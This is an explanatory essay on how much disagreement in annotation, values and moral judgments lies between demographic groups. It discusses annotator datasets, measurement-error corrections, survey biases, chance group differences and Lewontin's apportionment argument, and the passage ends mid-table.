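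The POPQUORN dataset shows this problem. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, repeated an earlier analysis of its offensiveness ratings, in which 262 annotators rated about 50 comments each. With a random effect for texts only, annotators aged 25–29 gave ratings 0.30 points lower than the reference age group, a highly significant difference with a standard error of 0.04. When the model also gave each annotator a personal baseline, the estimated difference was still 0.30, but its standard error rose to 0.16 and it was no longer significant. Every other significant demographic effect also lost significance. Hu and Collier tried adding annotators as a random effect too and left them out because the estimates barely changed, but the POPQUORN result shows that estimates can stay the same while becoming far less certain.

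We can use the change in the standard errors to work out how much personal baselines matter. If each person gives m ratings and a proportion ρ of the variation is personal, ignoring this makes the standard errors too small by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In POPQUORN the factor was about 3.6 and m was about 50, so ρ is about 0.24. In other words, roughly a quarter of the disagreement about the same comment exists because some annotators are generally stricter than others. The reanalysis had 16 demographic coefficients, so chance differences in strictness alone would explain about

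0.24 × 16 ÷ 261 = 1.5%

of the disagreement. The table gives 4% for this dataset, so more than a third of that figure may be chance.

Chance could produce the entire 15% in Social Chemistry 101, with 20 coefficients and the same value of ρ, only if about 34 people gave nearly all of its roughly 59,000 ratings. That seems unlikely, though a few very active annotators could account for part of the figure. Hu and Collier do not report how many people rated each dataset, so it is unclear how much each explanation contributes.

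Small samples can raise the marginal R squared for a similar reason. Hu and Collier later repeated the regression on samples of 600 instances from four of the datasets. The marginal R squared rose from 10.6% to 20% in the Kumar dataset, which has the longest list of characteristics, and from 1.4% to 3% in the politeness dataset. It hardly changed in the irony dataset and fell in the Sap dataset.

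### The comparison with voting

Hu and Collier contrast these low figures with the 2012 presidential vote, where personal characteristics explained 72% of the variation among 2,728 Americans. They suggest that political polarisation has made votes predictable, while whether a tweet is hateful is more open to personal interpretation.

The vote and annotation results are not directly comparable, because the predictors of the vote include attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, while most of the annotation datasets record only demographics. Political attitudes predict a vote well because people vote based on them. The vote data also involve only one question, so none of the variation can come from differences between texts.

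These two differences do not explain the whole gap. The Kumar dataset also includes attitudes and behaviour, yet even among ratings of the same text, the characteristics it records explain only 14% of the variation. The share explained also depends on the question. In the same election survey, personal characteristics explained 66% of the variation in approval of the president's handling of the economy, but 33% for views on same-sex marriage and 24% for views on adoption by gay and lesbian couples.

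When annotators label political texts, even their own politics may explain little of their disagreement. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), annotators sorted social media posts about an American election into categories such as conspiracy and speculation. The reported measure of association between an annotator's ideology and each label is Cramér's V, and its square is the between-group share of variation for a yes/no label. Ideology explained 7% of the variation in who labelled posts as speculation (V = 0.27), the largest difference between any of the groups, but 0.4% for conspiracy (V = 0.06).

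### Group effects that cancel out

Hu and Collier's regression assumes that a group difference is the same for every text, so it misses differences that change direction from one text to another. Suppose that men and women rate two texts as follows.

| | Text A | Text B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Women | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Men and women give the same average rating, and the two texts receive the same average rating. The regression would therefore give a marginal R squared of zero and put all the variation in the remainder, even though an annotator's sex perfectly predicts their rating of each text. All of the variation is group-by-item interaction, meaning that the difference between men and women depends on the text.

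Real cases are less extreme, but a regression can still miss much of the disagreement that groups explain. If men and women differ by half a standard deviation on every text, with men higher on half the texts and women higher on the other half, sex explains about 6% of the disagreement about each text but 0% of the disagreement in the regression.

Opposite effects within a demographic group can also cancel out. If white men are more lenient than average and white women are stricter, a regression that treats ethnicity and sex separately may find that being white makes no difference. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* stresses that such combined effects are common, especially those involving ethnicity.

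### Comparing agreement inside and outside groups

Comparing pairs of annotators who rated the same text avoids these problems. In the example above, two men always agree, and a man and a woman never do, so the effect of sex is obvious.

In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) measure how much the members of a group agree with one another and how much they agree with everyone else. Both measures correct for chance agreement, so 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. Dividing the first by the second gives the group association index. An index above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders.

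Prabhakaran and colleagues test whether an index could be due to chance by repeatedly shuffling the demographic profiles among the annotators, keeping each person's ratings together, and recalculating the index. This accounts for strict annotators, because a strict person keeps the same ratings and only gets a different profile.

They applied the method to two datasets. In DICES-350, 104 Americans each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. In D3CODE, 4,309 people in 21 countries rated the offensiveness of 4,554 online comments, with at least about 24 annotators per comment. The table shows some of the groups with significant results.

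| Dataset | Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Latino annotators | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| DICES-350 | White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| DICES-350 | White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| DICES-350 | Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |
| D3CODE | Western Europe | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.22 |
| D3CODE | North America | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 |
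| D3CODE | Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 |

In DICES-350, neither age nor sex had a significant index on its own, and among ethnic groups only Latino annotators did. Grouping annotators by both ethnicity and sex revealed more differences. White men agreed with one another unusually often, largely because they chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. White women and Asian women agreed less with members of their own group than with other annotators. However, the dataset had only nine white men and nine Asian women, so one or two unusual people could change these results.

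In D3CODE, six of the eight world regions had an index significantly above 1. Sub-Saharan Africa's index was 1.36, with agreement of 0.142 within the region and 0.104 with annotators from other regions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Because agreement was so low, a small difference produced a large ratio. Annotators from the same region still disagreed almost as much as annotators from different regions.

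In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of annotators in the D3CODE, DICES and POPQUORN datasets. Pairs agreed on whether a text was offensive 63–71% of the time overall. Sharing a demographic group raised agreement by at most 3.1 percentage points. For two groups of equal size, a 3.1-point difference corresponds to a between-group share of 4–5%.

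Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the variation among ratings of the same text each characteristic explained, after correcting for chance. No single characteristic explained more than 6.2% in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES. The higher figure for D3CODE may reflect country or region, which the other two datasets do not use as groupings. Comparisons of pairs include group differences that vary from text to text, so Hu and Collier's regression seems unlikely to have missed large effects of any single characteristic in data of this kind. Combinations of characteristics could still explain more.

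### Polarisation that no grouping explains

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, looked at polarisation instead of agreement. A text is polarised if its ratings form separate peaks. They start at the most common rating, move outwards in both directions, and find the largest rise in the number of annotators from one rating to the next. Polarisation is that rise divided by the number of annotators who chose the most common rating. If there is only one peak, the counts never rise, so polarisation is zero. Suppose that five annotators choose 1, one chooses 2, nobody chooses 3, one chooses 4 and four choose 5. The largest rise is from one annotator at rating 4 to four at rating 5, so polarisation is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6.

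If a grouping explains the polarisation, the ratings within each group should have a single peak. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos therefore searched four datasets for any set of at least three annotators with no polarisation among themselves, whether or not they had anything in common. Such a set existed for every conversation in DICES-350 and its companion, DICES-990. In the Kumar and Sap datasets, which have only five or six annotators per text, there was often no such set. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos call the remaining polarisation "inherent polarization", which no known or unknown grouping of the available annotators can explain. They suspect that some groups are missing when so few people rate a text.

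The number of possible answers may matter more. DICES annotators choose between three answers (safe, unsafe and unsure), and any five people choosing from three answers include three whose answers form a single peak, so the search in DICES was certain to succeed. The other two datasets use five-point scales. If five annotators rate a comment 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, the ratings of any three of them have a gap, and the lowest possible polarisation is 0.5. Yet the two who chose 1 might be men and the two who chose 5 women, in which case sex would explain most of the disagreement. The method cannot detect this because it excludes groups of two. Polarisation that no group of three or more can explain therefore results partly from having few annotators.

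### Race and gender in four datasets

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos then tested real groups with a new measure, which they call apunim. For each group, they average the polarisation among its members over all polarised texts, and compare this with random groups of the same size:

apunim = (polarisation within the group − polarisation within random groups) ÷ (1 − polarisation within random groups)

Polarisation is calculated for each text before averaging, so group differences in opposite directions do not cancel out. The table shows the significant results for race and gender.

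| Dataset | Annotators per text | Race or ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 123 | Black −0.04, Asian 0.07 | none |
| DICES-990 | about 73 | Black 0.09, Latino −0.13, white −0.12, other 0.08 | men 0.03, women −0.02 |
| Sap | 5–6 | none | men 0.09, women −0.24 |
| Kumar | 5 | Black 0.21 | none |

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that ethnicity and gender are consistent causes of polarisation, but the table supports a weaker claim. Race matters in three of the four datasets and gender in two. The value for Black annotators is negative in one dataset and positive in two others. Most values are small on a scale from −1 to 1. The largest in the study, 0.53 for transgender annotators in the Kumar dataset, is based on 31 ratings.

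The signs are hard to interpret. By the formula, a positive value means a group is more divided internally than a random group would be, but Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos interpret a positive value as disagreement with other annotators and a negative value as division within the group. The safest reading of a significant value is that the group's ratings are distributed differently from a random group's.

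The study's estimates of polarisation became more stable with more annotators per text but improved little beyond 20, which offers a practical guideline for new datasets. Only the DICES datasets have enough annotators to test this, so the number may not apply to more divisive texts or to scales with more points. Twenty annotators may also be too few for minorities. The measure needs at least three annotators from a group, but a group that makes up a tenth of the annotators will have only two among 20 on average.

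### Which annotators react to which texts

Maurer and colleagues examined which features of a text matter to which people. Their models combined up to 19 annotator characteristics with more than 300 text features, such as length and the number of slurs. The models included interactions among the annotator characteristics and between those characteristics and the text features, as well as a baseline for each text and each annotator. With so many possible effects, some would look important by chance, so they used a method that pulls weak or uncertain estimates towards zero, and counted only effects that still clearly differed from zero.

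In POPQUORN and in a dataset of hate speech ratings, no annotator characteristic had such an effect on its own. Most of the effects that remained came from features of the texts, such as negative words. But some groups reacted differently to certain texts. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. In the hate speech data, the effect of age depended on politics. Older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones if they were conservative and higher ratings if they were liberal. An analysis of age alone would average over these opposite effects.

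Maurer and colleagues also checked whether such findings hold for new annotators. They randomly split the D3CODE annotators into two halves that had rated the same comments, and analysed each half separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both analyses. A single study of how a particular group reacts to particular words is therefore weak evidence, even with thousands of annotators.

In the Kumar dataset, the only characteristics with an independent effect in all three subsets analysed were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Both are nearly the same question as how toxic the comment is, so it is unsurprising that they predict the toxicity rating.

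The study does not report how much of the variation any of these effects explains. Its method is also designed to remove small effects, so groups may differ even where the study finds no demographic effect.

### Moral beliefs and country

One characteristic, the importance that annotators give to the moral foundation of care, did have an effect of its own in both halves of D3CODE. D3CODE is unusual in recording annotators' moral beliefs as well as their country, so it allows a comparison of the two.

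Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, found that 39.5% of the variation in offensiveness ratings was due to differences between individuals, 2.9% to country and 0.7% to world region. Annotators thus differ a lot in how offensive they find comments overall, but little of that difference depends on where they live. The share for country may be too low, because all the annotators were fluent in English and rated English comments. But the way annotators were recruited could have made it too high, because their ages differed between countries. In China, which had the lowest average rating, more than two-thirds of the annotators were between 30 and 50, compared with less than half in every other country.

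Davani and colleagues then asked whether moral beliefs explain the differences between individuals. People who scored one point above their country's average on care, on a scale from 1 to 5, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity, the figure was 0.05 points. Both effects were highly significant, while the country averages for care and purity had no significant effect. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite work by Davani and colleagues for the claim that moral values influence such judgments more than geographic or cultural background.

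However, individual care scores appear to explain less of the variation in ratings than country does. Ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3, so their variance was about 1.7. Even if people's care scores typically differed from their country's average by a full point, which would be a lot on this scale, these differences would contribute only 0.14² = 0.02 to that variance. That is about 1%, compared with 2.9% for country. The estimated effect of a country's average care score was also larger than that of an individual's score (0.27 compared with 0.14), though it was not statistically significant because 21 countries are too few for a precise estimate. The other moral foundations could add to the 1%, but most of the 39.5% probably has little to do with the moral beliefs that the questionnaire measures.

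Moral beliefs and region also overlap, so the shares for moral beliefs and for country cannot be added together. *D3CODE* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, sorted the annotators into six clusters by their moral beliefs alone. The cluster that endorsed every foundation most strongly consisted mostly of people from South Asia, Sub-Saharan Africa and Arab countries, while the cluster with the weakest endorsement was mainly people from Western Europe, Oceania and the region around China.

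## How much within-group variation is measurement error?

Roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the variation in answers about values and moral dilemmas is probably measurement error, because many people answer the same question differently a week or a month later. Removing this error would raise a between-group share of 5% to about 7% or 8%. Error can be much larger when people label ambiguous texts. Some survey faults also shift the answers of whole groups, and small samples can make groups appear to differ when they don't.

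### Correcting for error

Some people answer a survey without reading it properly. Others read an ambiguous question differently from their neighbours, or judge more harshly because they are in a bad mood. The resulting differences in their answers count as within-group variation. They barely change the average of a large group, because errors in opposite directions mostly cancel.

Suppose that the total variance in the answers to a question is 100 units:

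- 10 units lie between groups
- 50 units are stable differences among members of the same group
- 40 units are error.

The measured between-group share is 10 of 100 units, or 10%. Without the 40 units of measurement error, the total would be 60 units and the between-group share would be 10 ÷ 60, or 16.7%.

Researchers can estimate the error by asking the same people the same question again. A person's two answers have the same stable part but different errors, so the correlation between them is the stable proportion of the variance, here 60 ÷ 100 = 0.6. The correction is then

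corrected share = measured share ÷ retest correlation

This works if the retest covers all the groups. Many retests cover only one country, so they measure the stable proportion of the variation within it, which is 50 ÷ 90 = 0.56 in the example. If b is the measured share and r is the retest correlation within groups, the formula becomes

corrected share = b ÷ (b + (1 − b) × r)

which again gives 16.7%. For questions on sexuality, where about 31% of the variation lies between countries, a retest correlation of 0.7 within countries would raise the share to 39%.

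The correction depends on the correlation between test and retest, which can be biased in either direction. Some people remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes the correlation too high and the correction too small. If people really change their minds between tests, the correlation is too low, and the correction removes real opinions along with the error.

### Eleven years of Dutch values

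Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, followed 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 between 2008 and 2019. Participants answered about three times on average, rating how important 34 goals and qualities, such as freedom and politeness, were as guiding principles in their lives. The researchers combined the ratings into seven values and calculated the share of variance in each that lay between persons (the ICC). It ranged from 45% for hedonism to 59% for conformity. The rest was variation in the same person's answers over time.

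Smallenbroek and Stanciu interpret the low share of variance between persons for hedonism as a sign that it changes most within individuals. But they measured hedonism with one item, "a comfortable life", and conformity with three, and a single item usually contains more error than an average of several. The number of items can't explain all the differences between values, because benevolence had four items but only 49% of its variance lay between persons.

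Little of the variation within persons was steady change. Smallenbroek and Stanciu's model let each person drift up or down at their own rate, and this drift explained only 1–2% of the total variance. Most of the remaining within-person variation must therefore be fluctuation, which could be measurement error or real but temporary change, for instance after losing a job.

The time between two answers helps separate error from real change. Error should be about as large after a month as after a year, while real changes accumulate. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite studies in which people's values had an average retest correlation of 0.75 over six weeks and 0.56 over one to two years. If hardly anyone's values change in six weeks, about 25% of the variance is error, and real change accounts for another 19% over the longer period. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different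 studies. If the estimate also holds for the Dutch data, about half of the variation within persons is error.

Three rounds of the same survey allow a better estimate. Suppose that answers correlate at 0.6 between neighbouring rounds and at 0.5 between the first and third. Each correlation is the reliability of the answers (the proportion of variance that is not error) multiplied by the stability of people's real views over that period. Multiplying the two neighbouring correlations therefore counts reliability twice, while the correlation between the first and third rounds counts it once:

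reliability = (0.6 × 0.6) ÷ 0.5 = 0.72

Error would then be 28% of the variance, assuming that reliability is the same in every round and that people's changes in the second period do not depend on their changes in the first.

How much of the unstable variation we should remove depends on what we want to measure. To measure how far groups differ in their views at one time, we should remove only measurement error. With a retest correlation of 0.75, this raises a between-group share of 10% to 13%. To measure how far groups differ in their lasting views, we should also remove temporary changes. With a correlation of 0.56, this raises the same 10% share to 18%.

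### Judging the same dilemma twice

Answers to moral dilemmas are about as unstable as answers about values. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all British, to rate six dilemmas on a seven-point scale. In each dilemma, one person could be sacrificed to save five. The participants rated the same dilemmas again 6 to 8 days later, with the characters' names changed. The correlation between the two ratings ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 and averaged 0.66. On average, 49% of participants changed their rating of a dilemma and 14% moved to the opposite side of the scale.

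Most of these changes do not seem to be reasoned changes of mind. In a third round, people who had changed a rating were more likely to change it again, whereas a reasoned change should usually last. Participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the scenarios accounted for only about 17% of the changes.

Country has little influence on answers to the trolley problem, even after correcting for this instability. In the 42-country study, about 2.4% of the variation in answers to Footbridge lay between countries. Correcting for the retest correlation of 0.72 that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for that dilemma would raise the share to about 3.3%.

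The correction matters more for political identity. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong list two retests of a moral foundations questionnaire, in which people's authority scores had correlations of 0.71 and 0.59 with their earlier scores. Political identity explains about 15% of the variation in authority scores, and the correction raises this to between 21% and 26%. Correcting for error in people's reports of their own politics could raise it further.

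When people choose between two options, we can estimate the unstable proportion from how often they disagree with themselves:

unstable proportion = chance that one person's two answers differ ÷ chance that two people's answers differ

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In one controversial case, 53% of choices favoured one patient, so two participants would choose differently about half the time. The average participant departed from their usual choice 14% of the time. Given how much participants varied in consistency, two choices by the same person would differ about 20% of the time. The unstable proportion is therefore about 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40%.

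In the uncontroversial cases, there was very little disagreement, and nearly all of it was error. In one such case, 99.2% of choices favoured the same patient, and participants departed from their own usual choice about 1% of the time. When people agree with one another, error can therefore be a large part of the variation even if they answer very consistently.

Some of the instability in such choices is real change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study of the same kind, with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated cases 6–20% of the time. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less a person's models agreed. Error alone would not produce this decline, and fading memory is an unlikely explanation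 because most cases in each session were new. Some participants came to base their choices on fewer of the patients' characteristics, while others changed in no clear direction.

Averaging over several dilemmas reduces error. *Are Utilitarian/Deontological Preferences Unidimensional?* reports a reliability of 0.89 for a set of dilemmas that 156 people in Helsinki answered. This figure is based on how consistently people answered the different dilemmas in one session, so it misses any error from a mood that affected all of a person's answers that day.

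### Rating the same text twice

Researchers who collect text ratings rarely check whether annotators agree with themselves. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported such a check. They then had 16 Americans label 200 texts twice, two weeks apart, for four tasks, such as deciding whether a text is offensive. Annotators gave the same label both times in 74.2% of cases, and two different annotators agreed in 66.7%.

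By the formula above, the unstable proportion is 25.8 ÷ 33.3, or 77%. Inconsistency in individual annotators' own answers could therefore account for most of the disagreement between them. The proportion is probably lower in most datasets, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and such texts tend to be ambiguous.

Measurement error could still make demographic groups' influence on ratings look much smaller than it is. In the POPQUORN dataset, about a quarter of the disagreement about the same comment arises because some annotators are generally stricter than others. If that strictness is stable, error accounts for at most three-quarters of the disagreement. The annotators' characteristics explain about 4% of all the disagreement, so they could explain as much as 4 ÷ 0.25 = 16% of the part that isn't error. The true figure is probably well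 below 16%, since annotators also have stable opinions about particular comments, and part of the 4% is due to chance.

People sometimes label the same text inconsistently for reasons other than carelessness. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated the subjectivity of 250 texts a second time. Their new ratings correlated at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier ratings, but at 0.68 with each other. Both may have come to understand the task in a similar new way.

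Even an expert's judgments of the same text can vary over time. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the plot, then repeated the task twice over the following months. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.47–0.73 for the segment boundaries but only 0.17–0.29 for the labels. The expert had devised the labels, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the inconsistency.

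### Biases that shift whole groups

Some biases affect most members of a group in the same way, so they change the group's average. Asking the question again does not reveal these biases, because they affect both answers.

**Response styles** are habits of using a scale regardless of what the question asks, such as agreeing with almost any statement. Mayer and Siegenthaler (2017) note that this habit distorts comparisons unless the groups have it equally, and that it is stronger in collectivist cultures and in those that accept large differences in power. It can raise or lower the between-group share of variation. Suppose two equal-sized groups really differ by half a standard deviation, which gives a share of 6%, but readiness to agree raises one group's average by 0.2 standard deviations. The share rises to 11% if that group already had the higher average and falls to 2% if it had the lower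 one.

A common remedy is to subtract each person's average rating across all items, as Smallenbroek and Stanciu did. The scores then show how much each value matters to a person relative to their other values. But this also removes any real tendency to care more about everything.

**The reference-group effect** arises when people compare themselves with their compatriots. Someone in a very obedient society may consider themselves only moderately obedient, because everyone around them is obedient too. This makes countries look more alike than they are, so the measured share of variation between countries is too low. *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues) found larger differences between people of different cultural backgrounds in the same country than between people in different countries. People in the same country presumably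 have more similar standards of comparison.

*What’s wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* disputes the effect with data from two international surveys. If people judged their social status only against their compatriots, average self-rated status should be unrelated to national wealth, but people in richer countries rated themselves considerably higher. This shows that people do not compare themselves only with compatriots, but such comparisons could still shrink the measured differences between countries. If every country's average moved halfway towards the overall average, the correlation with wealth would stay the same, but a between-country share of variance of 10% would fall to under 3%.

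Fischer and Schwartz ruled out the reference-group effect and response styles for abstract values. Their three datasets are somewhat reassuring, because a bias that depends on one way of asking should not affect all three in the same way. However, their conclusion may not hold for questions about specific conduct.

**Translation** can make the between-country share too high. If a word is harsher in one language than in another, it shifts the answers of everyone who reads that version. If countries had the same moral views but translation typically shifted a country's average by 0.3 within-country standard deviations, the between-country share would be 0.09 ÷ 1.09, or about 8%. A shift that offset a real difference would lower the share.

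Even a correctly translated question can mean different things in different countries, as the Turkish answers about equality suggest. Researchers can check whether the items in a questionnaire relate to one another in the same way in each country, and whether people in different countries who hold a value equally strongly give the same average answer to each item. They can safely compare countries' averages only if both are true. These checks need several items per value, so they can't be used on a single question about abortion.

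**Student and online samples** can bias the between-country share up or down, depending on whether they make countries look less or more alike. In the survey by Elbæk and colleagues, the share for moral identity was lower in the 28 representative samples than in all 67 countries. Variance between countries was 40% lower in the representative samples, while variance within countries was only 3% lower. The share was therefore lower because the country averages were closer together, not because representative samples contained a wider range of people.

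Coarse answer scales, such as yes/no questions, usually make the between-group share too low. Correcting for measurement error doesn't fully fix this, because people who are asked the same question twice can answer yes both times without revealing how strongly they agree.

### False differences in small samples

With k groups and N people, eta squared averages (k − 1) ÷ (N − 1) even when the groups do not really differ. If individual answers have a variance of V, the average of n people varies by chance with a variance of V ÷ n. The numerator of eta squared multiplies each group's squared distance from the overall average by the number of people in the group, so every group adds about V, whatever its size. The numerator averages (k − 1) × V, and the denominator, which adds up every person's squared distance from the overall average, averages (N − 1) × V. The 1 is subtracted in each case because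 the overall average is calculated from the same data. Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives the formula.

If 600 people are split into 60 groups that don't really differ, an average of 59 ÷ 599, or about 10%, of the variation will still fall between groups by chance. Many studies report no more than that for real differences between countries. With 60,000 people in the same 60 groups, the share expected by chance drops to 0.1%.

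ICC estimates correct for this by using the variation within groups to work out how much the averages would differ by chance. With equal groups of n people, a common formula is

ICC = (B − W) ÷ (B + (n − 1) × W)

where B is the top line of eta squared divided by k − 1, and W is the sum of squared distances from the group averages, divided by N − k. If the groups do not really differ, B and W are about equal and the ICC is close to zero. If eta squared is 15% for 60 groups of ten people, the ICC is only about 6%.

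An ICC estimate can be negative when the group averages happen to be closer together than chance would normally make them. Some software reports negative estimates as zero. An average over many questions is then slightly too high, because chance results below zero no longer offset those above it.

Random reshuffling estimates how large a between-group share chance alone would produce, and it works for any measure, including F_ST. Researchers keep everyone's answers but assign the group labels at random, then recalculate the share. They do this a thousand times and average the results. If the real share is higher than in 95% of the shuffles, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

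The shuffle should change only what is being tested. With annotation data, the labels must be shuffled between people, as in the test by Prabhakaran and colleagues, rather than between individual ratings. Shvets tested whether the expert's disagreements were concentrated in a few passages. When Shvets shuffled labels across the text, the disagreements looked more concentrated than expected by chance, but this shuffle also changed the total amount of disagreement. When Shvets kept that total fixed, the disagreements looked less concentrated than expected by chance.

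### What studies should report

To make a between-group share usable, a study should report:

- the number of people and groups, the group sizes, and how the researchers recruited people in each group
- the formula, and whether it corrects for chance differences between groups
- the variance between groups and the variance within them, so that readers can tell which is responsible for a large or small share
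- the exact questions and possible answers in every language
- a retest of some participants, with the time between the two rounds
- a margin of error for the share.

The retest does not have to be large. With 288 people, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong could estimate the correlation for each dilemma to within about 0.08.

Studies that compare countries should also test whether people use the scale the same way. One method is to have participants rate fictional people as well as themselves, as in *Comparability of self-reported conscientiousness across 21 countries*. If participants in one country rate the same fictional person as more conscientious than participants in another do, the two groups probably have different standards, and researchers can adjust their self-ratings accordingly.

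## Can small differences on each question add up to large ones?

Small differences add up to large ones if people's answers to different questions are unrelated. With 100 such questions on which two groups barely differ, we could guess a person's group correctly 93% of the time. Real answers are correlated, so the differences add up to much less. In an American survey with 83 questions, guesses were correct 69–81% of the time, depending on the groups. Even a small difference on one question can matter for national averages, the number of people with extreme views and the outcome of a vote.

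### Lewontin's genes and Edwards's reply

Geneticists have argued about this question for decades. Lewontin (1972), in *The Apportionment of Human Diversity*, used published data on 17 genes to find how much of human genetic diversity lies between races. He sorted the world's populations into seven races and measured the diversity of each gene with a formula from information theory:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

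Here p_i is the proportion of gene copies that are of variant i. H is 0 if everyone has the same variant and 1 if there are two equally common variants. Lewontin calculated H within each population, for each race as a whole and for the whole species. On average, 85.4% of the diversity was within populations, 8.3% was between populations of the same race and 6.3% was between races.

These percentages show how much knowing a person's group helps predict which variant of one gene they have. Novembre (2022) explains in *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity* that a message recording the person's variant could be 14.6% shorter on average if the receiver knew the person's population, and 6.3% shorter if the receiver knew only their race. Winther (2021) found in *Lewontin 1972 The Apportionment of Human Diversity Apportionment Check and Recalculation* that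 some arithmetical errors by Lewontin made the share between races too low. But later studies with other genetic data have also put about 80–95% of the diversity within populations.

Novembre cites an estimate that 91% of the variation in skin colour lies between populations, far more than for a typical gene. Lewontin argued that people therefore have a biased perception of how much races differ, and that racial classification has "virtually no genetic or taxonomic significance".

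In *Human genetic diversity* (2003), Edwards accepted Lewontin's percentages but rejected this conclusion, because Lewontin had looked at one gene at a time. Edwards imagined a gene with two variants, plus and minus, where 30% of people in one population and 70% in another have the plus variant. For this gene, 84% of the variation is within populations, close to Lewontin's figure, and guessing someone's population from their variant is wrong 30% of the time.

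Across 100 such genes, the average number of plus variants is 30 in the first population and 70 in the second, with a standard deviation of only 4.6 in each. Almost nobody in the first population has more than 50, and almost nobody in the second has fewer, so counting plus variants identifies nearly everyone's population. The between-group share is 95% for the count, even though it is still 16% for each gene.

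The count works because the genes are correlated when the two populations are combined, although they are independent within each one. Someone with the plus variant of one gene probably belongs to the second population, and is therefore more likely to have the plus variant of the others. Edwards showed that the two populations can be identified even without labels. Two people from the same population differ on 42 of the 100 genes on average, and two people from different populations differ on 58.

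Novembre argues that Lewontin and Edwards were answering different questions. Lewontin asked how much we can learn about a typical gene from a person's race, which is very little, while Edwards asked how much we can learn about a person's population from many genes together, which can be nearly everything.

### Adding up answers about values

The same reasoning applies to values. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by d = 0.3 on each of 100 questions, always in the same direction. The between-group share is about 2% for each question, and a guess at a person's group based on one answer is wrong 44% of the time.

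If answers are independent within each group, adding them up helps a great deal. With k questions, the gap between the groups' average totals is k times as large as for one question. The spread within each group is only √k times as large, because a person's high answers partly cancel their low ones. The standardised difference between the totals is therefore

D = d × √k

For 100 questions, D = 0.3 × 10 = 3. If we assign people to the group with the nearer average, we misclassify Φ(−D/2) = Φ(−1.5), or about 7%, of them. The between-group share of the variance in the total score is 9 ÷ 13, or 69%.

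Even then, members of the same group are not much alike. If we compare a random person's 100 answers with those of one random member of their own group and one of the other group, the outsider's answers are closer overall about 40% of the time. The total score picks out the one pattern that separates the groups, while a comparison of two people includes all their individual differences. Genetic data show a similar pattern. Novembre cites a study in which people from different populations were more alike than people from the same population about 20% of the time with 100 genetic markers, but never with many thousands.

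Answers about values are rarely independent. Someone who accepts divorce is more likely to accept abortion than other members of the same group are. If any two answers have a correlation of ρ within groups, the formula becomes

D = d × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ))

With ρ = 0.1, D falls from 3 to 0.91, the error rate rises from 7% to 32%, and the between-group share of the total falls from 69% to 17%. Even with an unlimited number of questions, D would be only 0.3 ÷ √0.1 = 0.95, and the error rate would still be about 32%. More questions would barely help because the answers share an influence, such as a person's general permissiveness, that does not cancel out when we add up the answers.

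The direction of the differences also matters. Suppose that answers still correlate at 0.1, but one group scores higher on 50 questions and lower on the other 50. Subtracting each person's total on the second 50 from their total on the first 50 removes the shared influence, and the error rate is then only about 6%. A correlation between answers therefore raises the error rate most when whatever makes individuals differ within a group also makes the groups differ.

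### Guessing Americans' groups from their answers

Bertrand and Kamenica (2020), in *Coming apart?*, tested how accurately a person's group can be predicted from their answers to 83 General Social Survey questions, on subjects such as abortion, religion, free speech and government spending. For each comparison, they drew equal numbers of people from two groups, so that random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They trained a combination of three machine-learning methods on 70% of the people, used it to predict the groups of the other 30%, and repeated this 500 times with new random samples.

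The table shows the percentage of correct guesses in 2016. The third column, which is not from the paper, estimates what that percentage would be if guesses were based on the ten most informative answers and those answers were independent within groups.

| Groups compared | Best single answer | Ten best answers, if independent | All questions | Questions on marriage, sex and abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
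| Liberals and conservatives | 71% | 87% | 81% | 75% |
| High and low income | 64% | 76% | 77% | 63% |
| White and non-white people | 67% | 78% | 75% | 55% |
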